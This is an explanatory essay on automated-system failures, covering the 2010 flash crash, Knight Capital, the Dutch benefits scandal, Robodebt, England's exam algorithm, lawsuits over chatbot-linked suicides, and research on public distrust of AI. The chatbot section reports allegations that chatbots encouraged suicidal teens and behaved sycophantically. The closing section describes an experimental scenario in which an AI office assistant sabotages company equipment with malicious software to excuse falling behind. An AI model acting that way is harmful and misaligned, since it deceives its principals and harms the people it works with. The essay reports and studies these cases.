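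Prices like these mostly came from "stub quotes", absurdly priced offers that dealers posted only to meet their duty to quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 the futures had recovered almost all their losses.

### Rival explanations and their remedies

In a June 2010 survey, before the investigation ended, more than 80% of American retail financial advisers chiefly blamed overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading, according to slides for *The Flash Crash*, from an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' work. The official findings shifted attention to the fund's sale. The Los Angeles Times headlined its 2010 article *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds*, though the article also described the cascade of computer-driven selling that followed.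 Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, read the same findings and concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

If the order was the problem, only a small change was needed. The fund or its broker could have set a price below which the program had to stop selling. The press identified the fund as Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the company replied that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract and had not meant to disrupt anything. Its orders made up less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* adds that Waddell & Reed had made similar trades for decades. The order may still have started the crash, but something else must explain why it did so much damage that afternoon.

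Kirilenko and colleagues looked for that explanation in how the market normally worked. They sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by behaviour and classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. These 16 had handled about a third of the volume on the three previous days. As prices fell, their holdings were related to price changes in much the same way as on those days. They had never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000.

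On this account, the crash could have happened without any malfunction. The market relied for much of its trading on firms that held only small positions, and they kept those positions small when a huge seller arrived. The remedy then has to change the market, perhaps by pausing trading automatically or by requiring some firms to keep buying. No firm had that duty in E-mini futures. The analysis covers only completed trades, so it can't show which orders firms cancelled before they were filled.

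Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* found suggestive evidence that trading between the futures and share markets had broken down, leaving the fund to rely on buyers in a single market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen proposed monitoring this cross-market trading more closely, much as seismologists use an earthquake's faster, milder waves to warn of the destructive ones.

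A very different explanation appeared in April 2015, five years after the crash, when British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of the American government. Sarao traded futures from his home in London. The CFTC (2015) charged him with "spoofing", which means placing orders without intending to complete them, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. His program placed four to six very large sell orders, kept them several steps above the best available price so that nobody would accept them, and eventually cancelled them. Sarao could then profit from the price movements they caused.

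Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he admitted the program was active for more than four hours on the day of the crash. The program's orders made up 20% to 29% of the order book's sell side, the list of offers waiting for a buyer. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, taking into account his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

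The plea established that Sarao had cheated and had contributed to a lopsided order book, but not that the market would have avoided a crash without him. Aldrich and colleagues examined every E-mini order that day, timed to the millisecond, and found that offers as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no relationship with later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that he could have caused the crash, though they could not rule out that some traders' programs had reacted to his orders.

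The CFTC alleged that Sarao had used his spoofing program on more than 400 trading days between 2010 and 2015. If the program could bring down the market by itself, there should have been many more such crashes. At most, spoofing was one of several conditions that had to coincide.

Prosecuting Sarao was a sensible way to deter spoofing, but it was doubtful protection against another crash. Aldrich and colleagues feared that regulators would accept it as a substitute for deeper reform, according to UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market ‘flash crash’* (2016). They also noted that if the government was right that one fairly small trader could do this much damage, the market was alarmingly fragile and would remain so after his conviction.

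### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces Knight's failure on 1 August 2012 to 2003, when the firm stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and nobody tested whether the old function still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code to them.

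When the programme began, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Because its counter was gone, the function kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. Its staff couldn't find the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which still held the old function, so those servers began to malfunction too.

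An engineer could reasonably call this a bug, and copying one file would have prevented it. The SEC's case nevertheless focused on the company's controls. A rule already required brokers to have controls that would stop erroneous orders, and Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving this system with those that had entered it. One account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 automatic emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them.

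The SEC's remark that a second technician could have averted the loss is weak evidence of bad management by itself, because it is easy to find the check that would have caught an accident after it happens. An earlier incident is stronger evidence. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using test data when the market reopened after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC said Knight "reacted to the events narrowly". Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

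Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had cost it, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule. In the order, it also warned more generally that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event, and it cited earlier cases against three exchanges. The SEC could therefore blame Knight for the bug and also treat the speed of trading as a danger for everyone.

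### What the safeguards prevent

The official findings on the flash crash included no recommendations, which surprised some people on Wall Street. But the SEC had already approved trading pauses for individual shares in June 2010, about five weeks after the crash, when the cause was still in dispute. It could act that early because a pause works the same way whether a fund, a spoofer or a typing error set off the fall.

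| Safeguard | In force | What it does | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breakers | From June 2010, later replaced | Paused a share for five minutes after its price moved 10% within five minutes | A fall that continues while buyers are absent |
| Limit up-limit down | From April 2013 | Blocks trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes (5% for most large companies), and pauses the share if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds | Trades at absurd prices, such as Accenture's one cent |
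| Market access rule | From July 2011 | Makes brokers check orders automatically before they reach an exchange | One firm flooding the market with erroneous orders, or with more than it can pay for |
| Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) | From November 2015 | Makes exchanges, clearing houses and large trading venues test their systems, plan for outages and report serious failures | Breakdowns in the infrastructure that all traders share |

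The SEC also banned stub quotes. Limit up-limit down improved on the first circuit breakers, which reacted only after a trade had taken place, so a single mistaken trade could needlessly halt trading in a share. The first breakers also did not operate in the opening 15 minutes of the day, when large numbers of Knight's orders began to arrive.

Each of the rules has gaps. The SEC had proposed the market access rule in January 2010, before the flash crash. The rule might not have stopped the fund's sale, which was a genuine order from a customer who could pay. It was in force when Knight failed, which shows that a rule achieves little if a firm misjudges its own compliance. Regulation SCI followed Knight's collapse but doesn't apply to ordinary brokers like Knight.

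Safeguards can also disrupt trading when many are triggered at once. On 24 August 2015, limit up-limit down produced nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that investors trade like a single share. With so many shares paused, traders struggled to work out what the baskets were worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. CFA Institute's *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* had earlier concluded that the reforms should reduce such disruptions but did not rule out another crash with a different trigger.

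### Were these "normal accidents"?

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents in which no single part seems to be to blame. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems are prone to such accidents when they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another so fast, and with so little slack, that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they arise from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

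The flash crash fits this account well. The fund's program used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders created volume by passing contracts among themselves, and arbitrage spread the fall from futures to shares. Each practice made sense on its own, but nobody had planned the combination. Coupling was tight because prices in Chicago affected prices in New York within milliseconds. The five-second trading halt can be seen as adding a little slack, enough for buyers to return. Aldrich and colleagues questioned how much the halt contributed to the recovery, because reports of share trades had been arriving up to 90 seconds late and the recovery also came just after the data feed began to mark them as late.

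The main objection to Perrow's theory comes from researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others observed air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled yet have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup checks and staff who report small errors. Perrow's supporters can answer that the theory predicts an accident eventually but doesn't predict when. This makes the theory hard to test, because no safe record, however long, would count against it. The theory also lacks an agreed measure of complexity or coupling, so people may be tempted to call a system complex only after it has failed.

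Knight's failure partly supports both sides. Several changes, each harmless when Knight made it, combined to cause a failure that confused the people trying to stop it, much as Perrow would expect. But Knight would probably have avoided the loss if it had retested old code, required a second check or read its error messages. Perrow knew that his theory could be used as an excuse. He argued that the 2008 financial crisis was not a normal accident, because the people in charge had been warned of the risks and took them anyway.

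### Why few people drew a lesson about AI

Almost everyone saw the 2010 flash crash as systemic in the financial sense, meaning that the trouble spread, but few people at the time thought it had anything to do with artificial intelligence. They had good reasons. The fund's program followed one fixed rule about volume and did not learn. The agencies that investigated were responsible for markets and could only impose market rules. The damage was financial, and the exchanges reversed the worst of it by cancelling trades.

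There were exceptions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of highly capable AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the crash to show that simple components can produce unexpected results when they interact. He also pointed out that a program will keep following an instruction even when the assumption behind it is no longer true, and that automation helped end the crash as well as cause it. The AI Incident Database later added the crash to its records.

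The crash supports Bostrom's lesson for fast automated systems that react to one another, whether or not they use machine learning, but it is weak evidence about a chatbot that gives one customer bad advice. The trading halt succeeded, but a similar halt may not work for AI agents operating across the internet, because they have no equivalent of the single exchange that handled every E-mini trade and could stop them all.

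Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the crash had seemed isolated until violent swings in the market for American government debt in October 2014 suggested that such events might be part of a "new normal". In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might all buy or sell at once. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely, which the fund's simple rule could not do. The European report by Cecchetti and colleagues proposed stronger circuit breakers, among other remedies. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI, and that they lacked data.

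None of these warnings about hazards depended on a crash that AI had already caused. American policy was moving the other way. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal to extend Regulation SCI to the largest brokers, along with another on conflicts of interest in the predictive software that brokers use with investors. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the authorities were taking a wait-and-see approach to AI in finance. It urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed around an AI-driven market shock. Such tests could help show, before a crash happens, whether different firms' models react alike.

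## How separate cases came to be seen as a pattern

Everyone trading during the 2010 flash crash could see that something had gone wrong. Automated decisions more often harm people one at a time. A parent gets a letter demanding money, or a teenager talks to a chatbot, and the family may never learn that others are in the same position. Somebody has to notice that the cases belong together before anyone can argue about a common cause, and somebody with legal powers usually has to obtain internal records to prove the connection.

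### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch tax office has paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, describes how officials reclaimed the allowance under an "all or nothing" approach. A parent who forgot a signature, or paid slightly less than her own share of the fees, could lose the whole year's allowance. As late as 2018 the highest administrative court upheld such a decision against a parent who had left €190 of €17,062 in childcare costs unpaid.

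Officials could also label a parent as malicious or grossly negligent, which ruled out a repayment plan based on what the family could afford. They applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later check of a random sample found the label unjustified by current criteria in 94% of cases.

After journalists exposed a benefit fraud by a Bulgarian gang in 2013, the Dutch tax office began checking many more applications before it paid. A model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications selected suspicious ones for staff to examine. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the model's use of applicants' nationality was discriminatory.

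Much of the worst treatment began with human officials. An anti-fraud team investigated childcare businesses, and the tax office then stopped payments to all the parents who used them. In 2014 it did this to 232 families who used the same childminding agency, a case officials called CAF 11. Because the families shared an agency, their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, could see that the office had treated them all alike. She complained to the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. He twice referred her to the tax office's own complaints department before opening an investigation in November 2016. In August 2017 he reported that the office had treated the families unfairly.

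Ministers still saw CAF 11 as an isolated case. Eric Wiebes, then the junior finance minister, testified that he thought it concerned "one case of one childminding centre". Officials had assured him that it could not happen again because the office had stopped cutting off whole groups in 2016. The fix may well have been real, but nobody asked how many other families had been treated the same way before then. Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, told the inquiry that the normal first question would have been "could that be part of a pattern?"

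The way the tax office handled complaints helped keep the cases separate. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist inside the office, advised its managers to compensate the CAF 11 parents. The managers decided instead to go through each family's paperwork again. When Snel wanted to pay compensation in June 2019, the government's lawyers warned that this would set a precedent, because it would be hard to distinguish these parents from others with similar experiences. Officials therefore had a financial reason not to find a pattern, and that reason grew stronger the more alike the cases were.

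The change came after reporters from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws asked the finance ministry in May 2019 what evidence of fraud it had. Officials checked their files and realised that the case against the parents was weak. That August the Socialist Party published a catalogue of victims' cases, which prompted further questions in parliament. In March 2020 two official reports confirmed that the problems went well beyond CAF 11. Members of parliament received Palmen's full memo only in December 2020, during the inquiry, and the government resigned the following month. The minister's change of mind had come about five years after the decision to stop the 232 families' payments. Parliament had debated similar complaints from parents at another agency as early as 2011.

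More than 69,000 parents eventually applied for redress, although the government did not recognise all of them as victims. According to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's publication service, the government had assessed every application by the end of 2025, and recognised parents had received an average of €40,400. Eerste Kamer (2026), a Dutch senate document, puts the budget at €11.3 billion. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, but that figure doesn't show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

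The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was only partly an AI failure, though many people abroad know it as an AI scandal. A risk model influenced who came under suspicion, and the discrimination was serious. But small errors became ruinous debts because of a strict interpretation of the law, which the courts upheld, and even a perfectly fair model would have sent some families into the same process. The 2020 inquiry doesn't show how much the software contributed, because parliament had excluded risk profiles from its terms of reference. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), did cover them. It found violations of privacy and equal treatment but blamed all three branches of government, and said the underlying patterns persisted.

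### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning. The welfare department began it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging".

Suppose a student works for half the year and earns A$26,000, then claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting zero income for each of those 13 fortnights. The robodebt scheme takes her annual income from the tax office and divides it by 26, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It then treats her as having hidden that amount in every fortnight she claimed, and she has to find old payslips to prove otherwise. The commission's expert explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumed a stable income, which many people on benefits, particularly students,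 did not have.

The error was treating an annual average as proof of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, though the arithmetic itself was correct. Staff had used averages before but had usually sought evidence from employers as well. Automation made it easy to skip that step for hundreds of thousands of people.

Counts of victims differ. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and quotes a minister's figure of 433,000 victims. Prime Minister Albanese spoke of more than 500,000 in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Some of the difference may come from counting people who received a debt notice but never paid.

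Victims of Australia's robodebt scheme found each other much faster than victims in the Netherlands did. In *royal commission blows lid on robodebt*, Wilkie (2023) recalls raising the alarm as a member of parliament in 2016, after many distressed constituents contacted him. Around the end of that year, volunteers set up a website, #NotMyDebt, where people posted their stories. Public recognition of the pattern was not enough to stop the government, which kept raising debts through the scheme until November 2019.

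The scheme's critics were also winning in the tribunal that heard individual appeals. The Canberra Times' *like reading your own obituary* describes a March 2017 decision in which Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled that averaging was unlawful. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous decisions at the tribunal's first level went the same way. But each decision settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department did not seek the more authoritative ruling that an appeal would have produced. The department could therefore lose the same argument repeatedly and still treat each loss as an exception.

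Lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid took the question to the Federal Court. When the first claimant sued in 2019, the department reduced her debt to zero, which left her with little to dispute. The second, Deanna Amato, also had her debt cancelled but continued her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had been unlawful. The department had used the same method on everyone else, so the concession undermined the whole scheme. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts and settled a class action.

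The Conversation credits activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid with winning a remedy. The order of events suggests that the court case was decisive, since the other three had been pressuring the government for almost three years.

The royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence, later established what officials had known. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) notes that the government handed over more than 958,000 documents. They included legal advice from 2014 that averaging was probably inconsistent with the law, and similar advice from a law firm in 2018 that the department had left as a draft. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, including rules against leaving legal advice in draft and a system for publishing tribunal decisions that affect many people. Either of these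 largely non-technical measures could have exposed the common cause years earlier.

### England's exam grades and the "mutant algorithm"

Students in England discovered without a lawyer's help that they had a problem in common. The 2020 exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, calculated grades with a statistical formula. Teachers predicted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the formula then set the number of each grade a school would get, mainly from its results in earlier years, and assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. A very good student at a school that had rarely earned top grades could therefore miss out on one because of earlier students' results.

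On 13 August hundreds of thousands of students received their A-level results, which decide university places. About 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. Students could compare grades with their friends within minutes, and Ofqual had published its method. Scotland had dropped a similar system two days earlier. The government gave in on 17 August and let students keep their teachers' grades where those were higher.

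Nine days later Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told pupils at a school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The phrase made the failure sound like an accident, but the formula contained no machine learning and did roughly what ministers had asked for. Johnson did not mention that in March the education secretary had instructed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of previous years, to prevent grade inflation. Teachers' predictions were on the whole generous, so Ofqual could not follow that instruction without overruling many teachers.

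That autumn, critics borrowed his phrase "mutant algorithm" to describe a government formula for deciding where England should build houses. The two formulas had no technical fault in common, but the comparison was fair if the critics meant that both let ministers present a contested political choice as a calculation.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Lawsuits over chatbots differ from the other cases because the AI itself produced the words that the families blame. They are also harder to prove. A miscalculated debt is wrong whatever else is happening in someone's life, but suicide usually has several causes, and a person may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress.

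Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google, alleging that the app was defective and had caused his death. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court files, the defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not a "product" under liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

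In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also ruled that the app counted as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as an alleged lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. A judge at this stage assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app had caused Setzer's death. But it made a pattern easier to argue for, because all of an app's users share its design even though each family's conversations are different.

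The next prominent case involved a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him practical help in ending his life. They also said OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used. In its court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released the especially sycophantic update that it later withdrew, so the update cannot have contributed to his death.

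On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI also published a statement that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In 2023, Microsoft had given a similar explanation for Sydney's behavior. These statements don't establish what happened in the boy's conversations, but together they suggest a weakness that other developers' models might share.

Lawyers and parents connected the cases. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, worked on both lawsuits, and Garcia testified at the same Senate hearing as Raine's father in September 2025. That November, the group and a law firm filed seven more suits against OpenAI in one day, four of them over suicides. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026.

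The cases now also cover a wider range of subjects. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a claim that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for a woman to come off her seizure medicine. In Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, parents allege that Gemini, on a school laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning her suicide.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states coordinated their suits, used the same lawyers and included long identical passages in their filings. The suits therefore show how many officials are willing to act, but they are not eight independent findings of the same fault.

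Researchers also cannot tell from a large number of lawsuits how often chatbots contribute to a death. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and it may have helped others. Researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or test how different models respond to the same conversations.

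### What courts and regulators have settled

As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen. Character Technologies and its co-defendants agreed in January to settle Garcia's case, and she formally dropped it on 15 October as part of a wider settlement with many families. The terms are not in the court file. Families may reasonably prefer compensation to years in court, but a settlement means that no trial will publicly examine the company's internal records, as the two welfare inquiries did with the governments' files. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, cites both the lawsuits and the company's struggle to earn revenue, so the bankruptcy can't be attributed to the deaths alone.

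The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, acted without waiting for a verdict. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The FTC did not accuse any of them of breaking the law, but it treated the matter as an industry-wide problem. It can also demand internal documents that a grieving parent has no way to see.

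Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind users regularly that the chatbot is not human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, excluding bots used only for customer service. It also requires a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, which operators must publish. If operators know that a user is a child, they must remind the child every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law but vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He objected that it could amount to a total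 ban for minors.

### How far each lesson reached

| Case | What the software did | How long the cases were treated separately | Scope of the official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | Selected applications for checks | About five years after the 2014 decisions | The benefits system, and the government's use of algorithms |
| Robodebt | Averaged incomes and raised debts | Over three years, despite early publicity | One programme, and automated decisions across government |
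| Exam grades | Fitted grades to schools' past results | Not at all | One set of grades |
| Chatbot deaths | Wrote the replies | Eleven months from Garcia's suit to the FTC's orders | Companion chatbots, and increasingly general-purpose ones |

How broadly officials applied the lessons of a case did not depend on how much AI it involved. Robodebt's calculation required only division, yet the royal commission proposed a legal framework for all automation in government services and a body to audit it. The Dutch government has opened a public register of its algorithms. These measures are sensible, because a fault in any large automated programme can affect thousands of people before anyone notices. But a register would not have stopped Dutch officials from reclaiming a year's allowance over €190, and focusing on algorithms can distract from the law that allowed such a demand.

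The response to chatbots, which involve far more AI, has been narrower. Courts rule on the product in each case, and California's SB 243 regulates one type of use, companionship. The law would probably not cover a pharmacy's customer-service bot that gave the wrong dose, even if it ran on the same model as a companion app. That boundary makes sense if emotional dependence is the common cause. If the cause is that models become less reliable in long conversations, or agree too readily with users, the law leaves out many systems with the same problem. Most of the evidence that could decide between these explanations is in the companies' test results and chat logs.

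## How people generalise from one AI failure to other AI systems

The inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal could demand internal records before deciding which cases belonged together. Most people have only a news report, so they have to guess which failures are related. Someone who reads that a pharmacy's chatbot put a customer in hospital may avoid that chatbot and also start to distrust another pharmacy's chatbot, which she knows nothing about. Psychologists have tested when people extend their distrust in this way, and whether they do so more readily with machines than with humans.

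### Mistakes by algorithms and by people

The main evidence comes from *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. The researchers preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before collecting data. In the basic design, participants read about a mistake that either an algorithm or a person had made in government work, then estimated how likely a different algorithm or person was to make a similar mistake.

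In the first experiment, 205 people read an article based on a real news story about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week, then cut this to 32 without explanation. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the cut and others that a person had, but the article was otherwise the same. Participants who had read about the algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm used by Kentucky was to miscalculate disability benefits, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The others rated a person doing the same job.

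The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Dividing the gap by the typical spread of the ratings (their standard deviation) gives the effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (5.32 − 4.84) / 1.32 ≈ 0.36

This effect is fairly small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random reader of the algorithm version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other version about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the versions made no difference. Longoni and colleagues found almost the same effect in a nationally representative American sample (0.35) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (0.34). They called it algorithmic transference because people transfer what they learn about one algorithm to another more than they transfer what they learn about one person to another.

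In the main experiments, all participants read an article about a failure before giving a rating, so the results can't show how much the article changed anyone's mind. Some participants may already have expected algorithms to be worse at the job. Longoni and colleagues partly addressed this in a later experiment by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong. Ratings still differed, at 5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person.

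### Why algorithms seem alike

Research on social groups has found that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Longoni and colleagues argued that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to others because they see algorithms as an outside group. When 502 participants rated how much the algorithms or people doing this work in different states resembled one another, algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46. In a statistical analysis, this perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in predicted failure. Participants' scores on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms made no difference to the effect.

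That analysis is suggestive, but participants rated similarity after predicting failure, so some may have chosen a similarity rating to justify their prediction. A further experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed perceived similarity directly. Longoni and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of participants that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. This group rated another algorithm's chance of failure at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among participants who weren't told this. Their rating was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.45 for a person. A developer whose system really does differ from a rival's could plausibly reduce the damage from the rival's failure by explaining the differences.

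Human oversight also removed the effect. After reading about an algorithm that had failed while working alone, participants rated another unsupervised algorithm at 5.39, but rated one at only 4.30 if a person would check its calculations before making the final decision. Longoni and colleagues reasoned that people don't see an algorithm working with a human as part of the outside group. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch mistakes. The effect was also stronger among people who were uncomfortable with new technology.

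People can distinguish between kinds of AI when asked. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities on qualities such as the capacity to think and to act morally. Ratings varied enough among the AIs that the paper warns against treating them as a single category, although participants still rated AIs differently from everything else on most of the qualities. A news story about one failure rarely prompts readers to compare kinds of AI, so they may think of AI in general instead.

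Longoni and colleagues called the effect overgeneralisation because government agencies buy or build their algorithms separately, so the systems are unlikely to resemble one another. The inference would be more reasonable for two pharmacy chatbots that run on the same language model. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, using scenarios based on reported incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a system's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of those caused by earlier decisions about design and release, such as how developers collected data. The public may therefore know least about some of the causes that would justify generalising from one system to another.

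Blaming the company may limit how far distrust spreads. In another of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, 299 people read about an algorithm, a person or a brand miscalculating benefits, and rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average rating was 5.14 for the algorithm, 4.46 for the person and 4.21 for the brand. Srinivasan's research, described earlier, found that consumers are more lenient towards a brand when an algorithm made the mistake. If both results hold outside experiments, a company that blames its software may protect its reputation while increasing distrust of its competitors' software.

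In a representative sample, people who had read about a failed algorithm were less willing to apply for disability benefits, even if they needed them, when their own state used an algorithm. The effect was small (d = 0.27) and based on what people said they would do, but it suggests that distrust could keep some people from claiming money they are entitled to.

### Immoral acts by one AI

A wrong calculation suggests that a system is incompetent, while an AI agent that deliberately gets around a restriction raises concern about whether AI systems will behave morally. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether one AI's immoral act lowers people's moral judgement of other AIs.

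In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In the immoral version, the assistant downloaded malicious software onto company equipment as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted colleagues' work, and many of them got into trouble for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant followed the rules and downloaded software it needed for work. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, such as breaking the law after being told not to by an authority, and how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to do them.

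The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but called the assistant Ezal, a name that sounded neither clearly human nor clearly artificial. Participants now judged AIs in general and humans in general.

| Group that participants judged | After a neutral act | After an immoral act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
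| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's immoral act damaged the reputation of both chatbots and human assistants, with no statistically significant difference between the two effects. In the second, such an act damaged the reputation of AIs in general but had no detectable effect on that of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues called this asymmetry a double standard.

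Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, participants still thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally (3.61 against 4.15). The phrase "double standard" could therefore mislead, because the difference was in how much a single case shifted people's opinion. Humans in general already had a worse reputation, and one more case of bad behaviour didn't change it much.

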